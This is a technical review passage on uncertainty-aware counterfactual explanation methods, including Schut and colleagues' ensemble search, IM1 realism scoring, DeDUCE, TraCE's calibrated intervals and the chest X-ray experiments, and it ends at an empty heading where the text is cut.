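The two quantities can also move in opposite directions during a search. With two classes, the entropy rises as the search approaches the decision boundary, while the cross-entropy to the target class falls. Beyond the boundary, every step that lowers the cross-entropy also lowers the entropy.

### What a confidence threshold guarantees

The search stops once the ensemble's average probability for the target class passes a threshold, which Schut and colleagues set at 0.99. This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on Proposition 1. As Smith and Gal point out, the epistemic part of the entropy cannot exceed the total. For two classes and an average target probability of $p$ (at least 0.5),

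$$\text{epistemic}\;\le\;-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The right-hand side falls as $p$ rises, so a minimum confidence sets a maximum epistemic uncertainty. With more than two classes, the limit is looser because the remaining probability can be spread among several of them. In the worst case, it is spread evenly:

| Minimum average target probability | Most epistemic uncertainty possible, two classes (nats) | Ten classes (nats) |
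|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.792 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.078 |

For two classes, a probability threshold of 0.50 does not limit the entropy, which can still reach its maximum of 0.693 nats. A threshold of 0.99 keeps the entropy below a tenth of that maximum.

The threshold also limits how low any one model's probability for the target class can be. If 50 models average 0.99, their probabilities fall short of 1 by a total of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so even a model that accounts for the whole shortfall gives the target class a probability of 0.5. With 20 models, the minimum is 0.8.

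These limits are arithmetic and hold even for a badly calibrated ensemble, so they don't show that a counterfactual is realistic. Adversarial attacks also raise the probability of a wrong class, which lowers the entropy. Smith and Gal tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that an attacked image has higher uncertainty than an unattacked one. For one standard attack on a dropout network, the AUC was 0.07 for entropy and 0.73 for epistemic uncertainty, so the attacked images nearly always had lower entropy but usually had higher epistemic uncertainty. A counterfactual can likewise meet the limit of 0.056 nats and still have more epistemic uncertainty than real images. Sokol and colleagues later argued for reducing epistemic uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on total uncertainty.

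### A search that changes one feature at a time

The simplified objective has no distance term, so nothing in it keeps the counterfactual close to the original input. Schut and colleagues left that to the search procedure, which they adapted from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a 2016 method for making adversarial examples. The search runs as follows:

1. The program starts from the original input and computes the gradient of the loss, averaged over the ensemble, with respect to every feature.
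2. It picks the feature with the most influence on the loss, leaving out any that it has already changed the maximum number of times.
3. It moves that feature by a fixed step $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss and keeps the value within its permitted range. (The published pseudocode has the sign the wrong way round, which would raise the loss.)
4. It repeats these steps until the average target probability passes the threshold or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

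For MNIST, pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the step was 0.2, and each pixel could change at most five times, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. The limit of 3,920 steps allows five changes to each of the 784 pixels. A user can set the program to report failure if it never reaches the threshold, and can lock features that nobody could change, such as a house's location.

Averaging the members' losses has the useful side effect of giving more influence to members that assign the target class a low probability. The gradient of $-\ln p_m$, the loss for member $m$, contains the factor $1/p_m$. So, other things being equal, a member that gives the target class a probability of 0.1 has nine times as much influence on the next step as one that gives it 0.9.

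Changing the most influential feature first tends to keep the number of changed features small, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. The program chooses each change based only on the next step, and it never undoes changes that later steps made unnecessary.

### Why adversarial training helps

The search is close to an adversarial attack with a stricter stopping rule, so the quality of its results depends heavily on the classifier. Schut and colleagues therefore recommended adversarial training where retraining the classifier is possible. This adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They made theirs with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss on the true label $y$:

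$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f,x,y)\big)$$

On MNIST they used $\varepsilon=0.15$, large enough to fool an ordinarily trained classifier 90% of the time without changing which digit a person would see. They followed each training step on ordinary images with one on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images.

They gave two reasons why adversarial training should help: earlier work had found that it improves uncertainty estimates, and it discourages a network from relying on faint pixel patterns that happen to predict the label. In their example, an adversarially trained classifier's gradients followed the shape of the digit more closely than an ordinary classifier's, so the most influential pixels were more likely to belong to a meaningful stroke.

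Work on larger images supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes robustness to adversarial changes as necessary for visual counterfactuals. In that paper, searching for a counterfactual with an ordinary classifier quickly made the classifier very confident in the target class, but added only fine-grained noise to the image. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) likewise notes that attacks on robust classifiers produce meaningful changes to an image, and describes using attacks directly as impractical for other classifiers.

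Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, credit Schut and colleagues with showing that plausible counterfactuals are "almost trivial" to generate for adversarially trained ensembles. They explain that a flexible network can learn many patterns that fit the data, including some that make it respond to meaningless changes. Adversarial training removes some of those patterns, so a search can no longer exploit them.

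They took the idea further by generating counterfactuals during training. Their method compares finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It also reuses counterfactuals from early in each search, when the changes are still small, as adversarial examples. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real target-class examples by 6% on MNIST and by 10–11% on a housing dataset and two credit datasets. It did not significantly change that distance on census data or on artificial data with overlapping classes.

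If a network is already in use, retraining it produces a different model, whose counterfactuals may not explain the original network's decisions.

### Scoring realism with IM1

To measure realism, Schut and colleagues used a score called IM1, from Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. It needs one autoencoder trained only on the target class, $AE_{y'}$, and another trained only on the original class, $AE_y$:

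$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_{y'}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_{y}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each autoencoder should be better at rebuilding inputs like those it was trained on, so a score below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class than the original class. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a barely changed 5 that the classifier labelled a 3 scored 1.81, while a more convincing change from a 5 to a 6 scored 1.04.

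Van Looveren and Klaise also proposed IM2, which compares the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes:

$$\text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_{y'}(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

Schut and colleagues dropped IM2 after testing both metrics on real MNIST digits, which should score very well, and random images from EMNIST, a related dataset that includes handwritten letters. IM1 scores differed significantly between the two sets, but IM2 scores did not. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) later found that IM2 gave an almost completely black image a better score than a recognisable 8, probably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct.

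Hvilshøj and colleagues found that IM1 ranked methods sensibly on average for MNIST but could be misleading for single images. For one image of a 1, the counterfactuals 7 and 0 looked about equally realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well. On photographs of faces, three methods had nearly the same IM1 (0.98, 0.99 and 1.03), and the one with the most realistic results scored worst. Very small changes can also score well because they add almost no reconstruction error. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows further examples in which the less realistic counterfactual has the better IM1.

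### Results on three datasets

Schut and colleagues compared their method with JSMA and with the method of Van Looveren and Klaise, which also pulls the counterfactual towards a class "prototype". A prototype is the average latent code of nearby training examples from a class, or a single nearby example if there is no encoder. The datasets were MNIST, the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data (cell measurements from benign and malignant tumours) and Boston Housing (suburbs with house prices above or below the median). They used ensembles of 50 networks for MNIST and 20 for each of the other datasets. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 test inputs, and lower is better in every column. L1 is the sum of absolute changes to the features.

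| Dataset | Method | IM1 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| | Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast Cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| | Van Looveren and Klaise | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston Housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| | Van Looveren and Klaise | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |

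The new method had the best IM1 on all three datasets and was the only one to score below 1. Its counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original inputs as JSMA's. On MNIST, an L1 distance of 38.3 equals changing about 38 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which takes at least 190 steps of 0.2.

The comparison with JSMA is more informative because the two searches are so similar. The new method's lead over Van Looveren and Klaise's is less certain. Van Looveren and Klaise's paper reports an IM1 of 0.94 on the breast-cancer data for the version that Schut and colleagues tested, which is far better than the 2.81 in the table and not significantly different from the new method's 0.89. Schut and colleagues used the published code and settings, and repeated the test with 19 inputs as in the original paper, but could not reproduce that figure. On MNIST, the older method did better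 when Schut and colleagues ran it than in the original paper (1.12 against 1.21). They also gave it a harder task there by choosing the target class at random, although it was designed to move to the nearest class.

The methods also used different input scales, which can affect IM1. Pixels ran from 0 to 1 for the new method and from −0.5 to 0.5 for Van Looveren and Klaise's. When Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals on both scales, the scores were up to 0.07 lower on the −0.5 to 0.5 scale. If each method was also scored on its own scale, the difference would have favoured Van Looveren and Klaise's method, so it cannot explain the new method's lead on MNIST.

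Schut and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the counterfactuals because they considered human evaluation hard to repeat at scale. The evidence for realism is therefore IM1 and the printed examples. In the examples, the search turned a 4 into a 9 by adding a white stroke, and a 0 into a 3 by adding a stroke in the middle and removing parts of the sides. In pictures of clothing, it split a dress down the middle to make trousers and added a zip to a pullover to make a coat.

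The new strokes were more jagged than real handwriting, because the search changes single pixels and nothing in the objective rewards smooth lines. Schut and colleagues considered this acceptable in an explanation, where showing a person which stroke to add matters more than realism. But the result also shows that 50 networks can agree on a digit with more than 99% confidence even when its strokes don't look real.

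### How many models the ensemble needs

Schut and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of different sizes, with and without adversarial training. IM1 improved as they added models, but the gains levelled off after about 10, probably because the uncertainty estimates had stopped improving. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but led to larger, less sparse changes.

A separate test on the breast-cancer data suggests why ensembling and adversarial training both help. A single network with ordinary training had about the same entropy on real test cases as on random numbers, so low entropy didn't indicate realistic data. An ensemble of 50 networks with adversarial training clearly separated the two. The test changed both factors at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

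Training and running even ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as one. In *DeDUCE*, Höltgen, Schut and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same benefit from a single network. They used a residual network, a common type of image classifier, and limited how much each layer could stretch or compress differences between inputs, so that distances between the network's internal features remained meaningful. They then fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class's training images. An input whose features are unlikely under these distributions has high epistemic uncertainty.

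DeDUCE changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel that most improves a combination of the target class's probability and the likelihood of the features under the target class's distribution. It stops as soon as the target probability passes 50%. This low threshold puts almost no limit on epistemic uncertainty, so DeDUCE has to measure and reduce it directly. DeDUCE also does not try to avoid ambiguity, because Höltgen and colleagues wanted to help engineers debug classifiers, so they preferred counterfactuals just across the decision boundary.

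On MNIST, DeDUCE found a counterfactual in every attempt and changed 21 pixels on average, compared with 26 for JSMA and 155 for Van Looveren and Klaise's method. DeDUCE took 3 seconds per image, while Van Looveren and Klaise's method took 110. Höltgen and colleagues left out the 2021 ensemble method because it cannot run on a single network, so the experiment doesn't show how much realism DeDUCE gives up by using less computation.

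They measured realism by how closely a separate image generator could match each counterfactual. Lower scores are better. DeDUCE scored 22.5, about the same as Van Looveren and Klaise's method (23.0) and better than JSMA (23.9), but real digits scored 15.4. A method that searches an autoencoder's latent space scored 20.1, though it failed in 27% of attempts. Its score may overstate how realistic its images are, because the same autoencoder's plain reconstructions of real digits scored 14.6, better than the digits themselves.

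## 2020 to 2022: training a calibrated model before searching (TraCE)

Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble takes a lot of computation. A group led by Jayaraman Thiagarajan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to reduce this by training a second network alongside the classifier to predict how far off the classifier's scores were likely to be. They then used both networks to search for counterfactuals. Their 2020 version explained a skin lesion classifier, and the better-known 2022 version, TraCE, explained a chest X-ray classifier. The two versions have similar parts but treat uncertainty in opposite ways.

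### The skin-lesion explainer

In *Calibrating Healthcare AI*, Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020) used 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions, each with one of seven diagnoses. They compressed each image into ten numbers with DIP-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder that discourages correlations between these numbers. They chose it because changing one number then often changes the image in a way people can interpret.

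A predictor, $f$, mapped the ten numbers to seven logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. An interval estimator, $g$, used the same numbers to estimate a half-width $\delta$ for each logit $\hat y$, so each class had an output interval from $\hat y-\delta$ to $\hat y+\delta$.

Calibrating such intervals requires a true numerical value for them to contain, but a diagnosis is a category. Thiagarajan and colleagues therefore converted each label into target logits of 1 for the correct class and −2 for each of the other six, which correspond to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.04 respectively. They trained the intervals to contain the target logits 70% of the time.

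The resulting classifier had a macro accuracy (an average over the classes) of 0.739, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary network trained on the same codes and 0.703 for a random forest, the best of the other baselines. The researchers also simulated having an expert label the 10% of images on which the model was least confident, by using the true labels for those images. Combined accuracy was then 80%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

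To explain a prediction, the program starts from the image's code $z_t$ and solves

$$\arg\min_{z}\;\;\eta_1\lVert z_t-z\rVert_2^2-\eta_2\,g(z)+\eta_3\,H(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ stands for the predicted probabilities and $H$ for their entropy. Like CLUE, this search has no target class and can end in any diagnosis. Thiagarajan and colleagues set $\eta_2=0.5$ and $\eta_3=0.2$, and varied $\eta_1$ to control how far the counterfactual moved. Reversing the sign of the entropy term finds images on which the classifier is less confident.

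Some counterfactuals made the lesion more intense, and one removed a faint tail that had made the classifier's prediction uncertain. In another, a very small move in latent space ruled out a common mole. The search also showed that the classifier responded to the corners of some images, which have no medical meaning. These are a few printed examples, so they don't show how often the corners influenced a diagnosis.

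### Why the sign on interval width changed

The minus sign in front of $g(z)$ makes the search favour wide intervals. Thiagarajan and colleagues reasoned that a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. That is correct for a fixed prediction, but $g$ does not change during the search, so the search can only get a wider interval by moving to a code for which $g$ already gives one. A wide interval suggests that the classifier's scores are less accurate there. Because the entropy term favours confident predictions, the objective could lead to a prediction that looks confident but has a large margin of error.

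The published weights strongly reward a larger half-width. With seven classes, entropy can fall by at most 1.95 nats, from an even split to certainty, which improves the objective by 0.39 at the entropy weight of 0.2. Half-width has a weight of 0.5, so an increase of only 0.78 improves the objective by the same amount.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) argued that calibrated intervals should also be as tight as possible. TraCE follows this principle by penalising interval width. It also adds a term that falls to zero when a chosen target lies well inside the interval.

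The width penalty is necessary because a very wide interval can contain the target even if the prediction has barely changed. For example, if the target logit is 2 and the classifier's score is −1 with a half-width of 3.1, the interval runs from −4.1 to 2.1 and contains the target, although the score is still 3 below it. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022) describes the penalty as a way to avoid such "trivial solutions".

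### The parts of TraCE

TraCE stands for "Training Calibration-based Explainers", as Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2021) spelled it out in the title of an earlier manuscript. The method first trains an autoencoder, a predictor $F$ and an interval estimator $G$. It then finds each counterfactual by optimisation, so there is no separate explainer network.

The autoencoder compresses a greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels into 100 numbers. It is a Wasserstein autoencoder, trained to rebuild each image accurately and to make the codes of all the training images together follow a simple distribution chosen in advance. If they do, points between the codes of real images should also decode into plausible X-rays, which is necessary for searching the latent space. Thiagarajan and colleagues added a third training aim, structural similarity between the original and rebuilt images, because it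 improved the reconstructions. They gave it no weight for the first 20 passes through the data and full weight for the remaining 130.

The predictor $F$ is a seven-layer network that takes the 100-number code and returns one logit for each class. It can also predict a continuous value, such as a patient's age. The interval estimator $G$ is a six-layer network that takes the same code and returns the half-width of an interval around each output of $F$.

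Since $F$ takes the code as input, not the image, the search starts from exactly the input that $F$ classified. TraCE therefore avoids CLUE's problem with details that the decoder fails to reproduce. However, the user sees the decoded counterfactual, and encoding that image again may give a slightly different code and therefore a different prediction.

### How the predictor and intervals improve each other

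TraCE trains $F$ and $G$ with a version of Learn-by-Calibrating, a method that Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan (2019) introduced for models that predict numbers. It alternates between the two networks, updating one while holding the other fixed.

When it updates $G$, it minimises the gap between the desired coverage $\alpha$ and the share of the $N$ training examples whose intervals contain the target:

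$$\mathcal{L}_G=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\alpha-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{i,k}-\delta_{i,k}\le y_{i,k}\le \hat y_{i,k}+\delta_{i,k}\big]\right|$$

Here $i$ indexes examples, $k$ indexes classes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. TraCE uses $\alpha=0.9$. Its target logits again come from softened labels, which give each wrong class a small probability, such as 0.01.

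When the method updates $F$, it keeps the half-widths fixed and minimises a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\;\hat y_{i,k}-\delta_{i,k}-y_{i,k}+\tau)+\max(0,\;y_{i,k}-\hat y_{i,k}-\delta_{i,k}+\tau)\Big]$$

The loss for an example is zero if the target lies inside both ends of the interval by at least the margin $\tau$ = 0.05. Otherwise, the loss pushes the prediction towards the target.

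Suppose the intervals contain 90 of 100 targets. Training then moves $F$'s predictions closer to the targets, so intervals with the same half-widths now contain 96. Coverage is too high by 0.06, and $G$ narrows the intervals until they again contain about 90. Some targets now lie outside their intervals or too close to an edge, and $F$ is trained to correct this. *Designing accurate emulators for scientific processes using calibration-driven deep models* (2020), the account of Learn-by-Calibrating that the TraCE paper cites, contrasts this with adversarial training, because both networks are trained towards better-calibrated intervals instead of having opposing objectives.

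That paper updated the predictor twice for each update of the interval estimator. It sometimes got better test results by training the two networks on separate halves of the data, probably because a network's errors tend to be smaller on its training examples than on new ones. If $G$ learns only from the predictor's training examples, its intervals may be too narrow.

The hinge loss also removes the reward for ever higher confidence on correct answers, which Guo and colleagues had identified as the cause of overconfidence. The target logits are finite, and a score that is too high counts as an error. If the target is 2 and the model predicts 2.6 with a half-width of 0.3, the interval starts at 2.3 and lies entirely above the target.

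The evidence for Learn-by-Calibrating as a training method comes mainly from regression. On eight public datasets, Thiagarajan and colleagues found that it had lower prediction and calibration errors than four other methods that estimate uncertainty. Its calibration error ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 across the datasets, while the lowest calibration error among the other four methods ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. In the later emulator experiments, the gains in accuracy were largest when prediction errors were strongly skewed, which ordinary squared-error training handles poorly. These results don't show whether the method also produces well-calibrated intervals for image classes.

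### How to train on a count

$\mathcal{L}_G$ is hard to optimise by gradient descent because widening an interval slightly usually leaves the number of targets it contains unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) demonstrated this with ten evenly spaced target values and a required coverage of 80%. The penalty on width always had a gradient, but the coverage count changed only in jumps, which gave gradient descent nothing to follow. Training therefore kept shrinking the interval instead of settling at the best solution.

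Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Building Calibrated Deep Models via Uncertainty Matching with Auxiliary Interval Predictors*, replaced the yes-or-no indicator with a steep sigmoid curve. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$\mathbb{1}[l\le y\le u]\;\approx\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(s\,(y-l)(u-y)\big)$$

where $s$ is a large number. The product $(y-l)(u-y)$ is positive if the target is inside the interval, zero at an edge and negative outside.

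For an interval from 0.2 to 2.2 with $s=10$, a target of 2 counts as 0.97 of a hit, a target of 2.3 as 0.11, and a target exactly at the edge as one half. Moving an edge slightly now changes the total, so $G$ can learn from it. Targets far inside or outside the interval still have almost no influence.

The TraCE paper gives only the hard count. But the emulator paper it builds on describes its own loss as similar to this earlier one, so TraCE presumably uses the same approximation. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) still uses the technique, multiplying two steep sigmoids, one for each end of the interval.

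### What the intervals can miss

The earlier versions of Learn-by-Calibrating also penalised wide intervals while training $G$. They added the distances from the target to the two ends of the interval. For a symmetric interval, these distances sum to

$$|\hat y+\delta-y|+|y-(\hat y-\delta)|=2\max\big(\delta,\;|y-\hat y|\big)$$

If the interval contains the target, the sum equals the interval's width, so narrowing the interval reduces the penalty. If the interval misses the target, the sum is twice the prediction error, which doesn't depend on the width. The penalty therefore never makes an interval shrink further away from a target it has already missed. The width penalty in *Selective Prediction Intervals* has the same property.

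The 2019 paper on uncertainty matching went further and added a term that moves each half-width towards the actual prediction error, so the widths vary with the difficulty of the input. TraCE's published loss for $G$ has neither term. It would still penalise intervals that were enormous for every image, because they would contain 100% of the targets instead of 90%. But it measures only average coverage, so many different sets of widths can achieve the right average.

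Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays are clear and the other 20 are so ambiguous that either label is equally likely. If $F$ classifies the clear ones correctly and guesses on the rest, it gets about 10 of the guesses right. Narrow intervals around all its predictions would then contain 80 + 10 = 90 targets. The coverage error would be zero, even though the intervals were narrow for the ambiguous X-rays too. Preferring narrow intervals would therefore not steer a search away from ambiguous images.

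The intervals also don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the intervals still need a rigorous analysis. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to capture because $G$ is a single network trained only on the codes of real images, and nothing in its training makes it widen the intervals for other codes. The members of an ensemble may at least give different predictions for an unfamiliar input.

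TraCE therefore relies partly on the autoencoder and the distance term to keep the search near real data. Sokol and colleagues describe TraCE as producing confident counterfactuals by minimising uncertainty. They regard using a latent space to approximate the region of real data as a substitute for measuring uncertainty, and warn that such substitutes can be unreliable, for example when they don't suit the type of model being explained.

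### The search objective

For an X-ray with code $z$ and a chosen target $\bar y$, TraCE solves

$$\bar z=\arg\min_{\hat z}\;\;\eta_1\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\eta_2\,\mathcal{L}(\hat y,\delta,\bar y)+\eta_3\,\delta$$

where $\hat y=F(\hat z)$ and $\delta=G(\hat z)$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the same hinge loss as before, with the chosen target in place of the true label:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat y,\delta,\bar y)=\max(0,\;\hat y-\delta-\bar y+\tau)+\max(0,\;\bar y-\hat y-\delta+\tau)$$

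$F$ and $G$ stay fixed while the search changes the code. The decoder runs once, to turn the final code into an image, whereas CLUE decodes an image at every step. The formula treats $\delta$ as a single number, although a classifier has a half-width for each class.

The following example considers one logit with a target of 2 and compares two candidate codes, A and B:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
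|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Half-width | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Interval | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 |
| Width penalty at $\eta_3=0.2$ | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Both intervals contain the target with at least 0.05 to spare, so both hinge losses are zero. Without the width penalty, the search would choose whichever candidate was closer to the original code. The penalty gives B an advantage of 0.14, so the search will choose B even if it is further away, as long as $\eta_1$ times its extra squared distance is less than 0.14. This limits the extra squared distance to 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28 at $\eta_1=0.5$ and to 2.8 at $\eta_1=0.05$.

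With its weight of 0.5, the 2020 objective would instead have given A an advantage of 0.35 over B because A's interval is wider.

Suppose there are two classes and the other class has a logit of −2. The predicted probability of the target class is then 0.96 for A and 0.98 for B, which are nearly equal. At the lower ends of the intervals, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.97. An objective based only on the point predictions would not reflect most of this difference.

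Thiagarajan and colleagues chose $\eta_2=0.5$, $\eta_3=0.2$ and a range of 0.05 to 0.5 for $\eta_1$ after testing settings on 500 random images. Lowering $\eta_1$ step by step produces a series of counterfactuals for the same patient, each allowed to move further from the original. In the chest X-ray experiments, the lungs became gradually more opaque across such a series.

The margin also means that, once the prediction equals the target, there is no benefit in narrowing the interval below a half-width of 0.05. Below that point, both parts of the hinge loss are positive, and each further reduction of 0.01 lowers the width penalty by 0.002 but raises the weighted hinge loss by 0.01.

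The penalty discourages the wide-interval shortcut but doesn't rule it out. The earlier example, with a score of −1 and a half-width of 3.1, has a hinge loss of zero and a width penalty of 0.62. Candidate B's total for these two terms is 0.56 lower, but at $\eta_1=0.5$ the search still prefers the earlier example if B is more than 1.12 further away in squared distance. The search could then return a code whose score has hardly moved towards the target. TraCE has no condition that guarantees a change of class, whereas the 2021 ensemble search continues until the target class passes a probability threshold.

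### A model trained for its own explainer

TraCE's main limitation is that it explains only the model it has trained. A hospital cannot apply it unchanged to a classifier already in use, which probably reads pixels instead of codes and has no matching interval estimator. The hospital could train $F$ and $G$ on its own X-rays, but $F$ would be a different model. $F$ might rely on the lungs while the classifier in use relied on a mark left by the scanner, and counterfactuals from $F$ would then give false reassurance about that classifier.

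The lesion experiment shows that this difference can matter. The ordinary network and the one trained for calibration used the same codes but differed in accuracy, so they must have classified some images differently. This is less of a problem for a team that is still building its classifier, because the team can deploy $F$ itself, which the lesion results suggest may even be more accurate.

In the TraCE paper, Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the method as flexible. In their account, it can use any uncertainty estimator, or a model trained in some other way to be well calibrated. Their baselines show how the substitution works. For an ensemble, or for one network run several times with dropout, they take the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the predictions and minimise

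$$\eta_1\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\eta_2\left[\frac{(\bar y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\sigma^2\right]$$

The bracketed term is low when the predictions agree and are close to the target. If $\mu$ misses the target by a fixed amount, the term is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the miss, so it penalises agreement on the wrong answer. Using the numbers from the earlier example and treating the half-widths as standard deviations, the term is 0.32 for A and −0.98 for B. At $\eta_2=0.5$, B's advantage is 0.65, compared with 0.14 under TraCE's own objective. Replacing the uncertainty estimator therefore also changes the trade-off between distance and certainty.

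This reply shows that TraCE doesn't depend on Learn-by-Calibrating, but it only partly answers the objection about retraining. The ensemble baseline requires five new models. The dropout baseline requires a network trained with dropout, and a hospital's classifier may not be one. The other calibrated baselines also change the training. One trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels, and another adds a term that lowers the model's confidence when repeated predictions vary.

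It would be less disruptive to keep the existing classifier and train only $G$. The update for $G$ already treats the predictor as fixed and needs only its outputs, so the widths would describe the errors of the classifier in use. If that classifier reads pixels, the search would have to decode an image at every step, and the decoder could again lose details. The TraCE paper does not test this option.

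The same research group also tried starting from a finished classifier. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) proposed DISC, a method for cases where privacy rules prevent access to the training data. DISC fits a new network to each image and relies on that network's structure to keep the result natural-looking, so it needs no pre-trained image generator. It also compares the original and the counterfactual using the classifier's internal features.

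That wasn't enough to produce meaningful changes. When the goal was to have a face classified as smiling, the basic version changed the classifier's prediction without clearly changing the expression. The researchers got their best results after adding a loss predictor, a small network that estimates how large the classifier's error will be on a given image. The search then also aimed for a chosen level of predicted error.

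To measure the improvement, they trained a new classifier on real non-smiling faces and counterfactual smiling ones, then compared its accuracy on real test images with the original classifier's. A small gap means the counterfactuals contain much of what distinguishes a real smile. The gap was 0.26 without the loss predictor and 0.08 with it. On skin lesions, it fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

The researchers trained the loss predictor jointly with the classifier on the original training data, so someone who has only an ordinary trained classifier cannot use the version of DISC that works best.

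## 2022: what the chest X-ray experiments with TraCE found

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested TraCE on the RSNA pneumonia detection challenge, a public collection of 30,000 chest X-rays that six radiologists labelled. Half of the images show cloudy areas in the lungs linked to pneumonia or similar conditions, and 7,500 show nothing wrong. The classifier had to distinguish the first group ("abnormal") from the second ("normal"). The remaining 7,500 images fit neither description and were presumably not used.

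The main comparison tested TraCE against five alternatives on 500 randomly chosen images that the models had not seen in training. The alternatives were plain training without calibration, mixup (training on blended images), uncertainty-weighted confidence calibration or UWCC (lower confidence where repeated predictions vary), Monte Carlo dropout with five predictions per image, and an ensemble of five networks.

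All six methods searched the same 100-dimensional latent space. Thiagarajan and colleagues set the weights in each search so that the average distance from the original code was similar for every method. The comparison therefore shows how much each method achieves when it moves roughly the same distance.

### Changing the diagnosis

In this paper, "proximity" means the average distance, in latent space, from the counterfactual to the nearest training images of any class, so it measures plausibility rather than closeness to the original input. The realism score uses distances between images in the internal features of a pre-trained image classifier. For each real image, the distance to its $K$-th nearest real neighbour is divided by its distance to the counterfactual, and the score is the largest of these ratios. A score above 1 means the counterfactual is closer to some real image than that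 image's $K$-th nearest real neighbour is.

| Method | Validity (higher is better) | Confidence (higher) | Sparsity (lower) | Proximity (lower) | Realism (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 4.59 | 1.16 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 4.09 | 1.19 |
| UWCC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.26 | 1.16 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 4.57 | 1.18 |
| Five-model ensemble | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 3.68 | 1.21 |
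| TraCE | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 3.73 | 1.33 |

TraCE changed the predicted class for about 435 of the 500 images, compared with 400 for the ensemble and 340 for plain training. The paper's text gives slightly higher validity figures for TraCE and plain training, 0.88 and 0.69. It also claims that TraCE beat the other calibration and uncertainty methods on every measure, but the ensemble did better on proximity by 0.05, about a tenth of the spread between images.

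The gap in validity between TraCE and the ensemble is larger than the choice of 500 test images would usually produce by chance. But the figures are averages over images, not over repeated training runs, so they don't show how much retraining all the models would change the ranking.

Better training of the classifier may account for much of the improvement. Plain training, mixup and UWCC all use the same search, which minimises the distance plus the cross-entropy to the target class. Changing only the training raised validity from 0.68 to 0.78 or 0.79, more than half the way to TraCE's 0.87. TraCE changes both the training and the search, but Thiagarajan and colleagues did not test its classifier with the other methods' search, or its search without the penalty on wide intervals, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

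TraCE's counterfactuals are more confident than the others in the table, but their average target probability of 0.81 is well below the 0.99 that Schut and colleagues required. About one search in eight did not change the class.

The sparsity figures are hard to interpret. The paper reports that TraCE changed 23% of pixels, or about 11,500 of the 50,176 in each image, and its published formula counts any change in a pixel, however small. But a decoder normally alters almost every pixel at least slightly, so the calculation presumably involved rounding or a threshold that the paper doesn't mention.

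### Changing the predicted age

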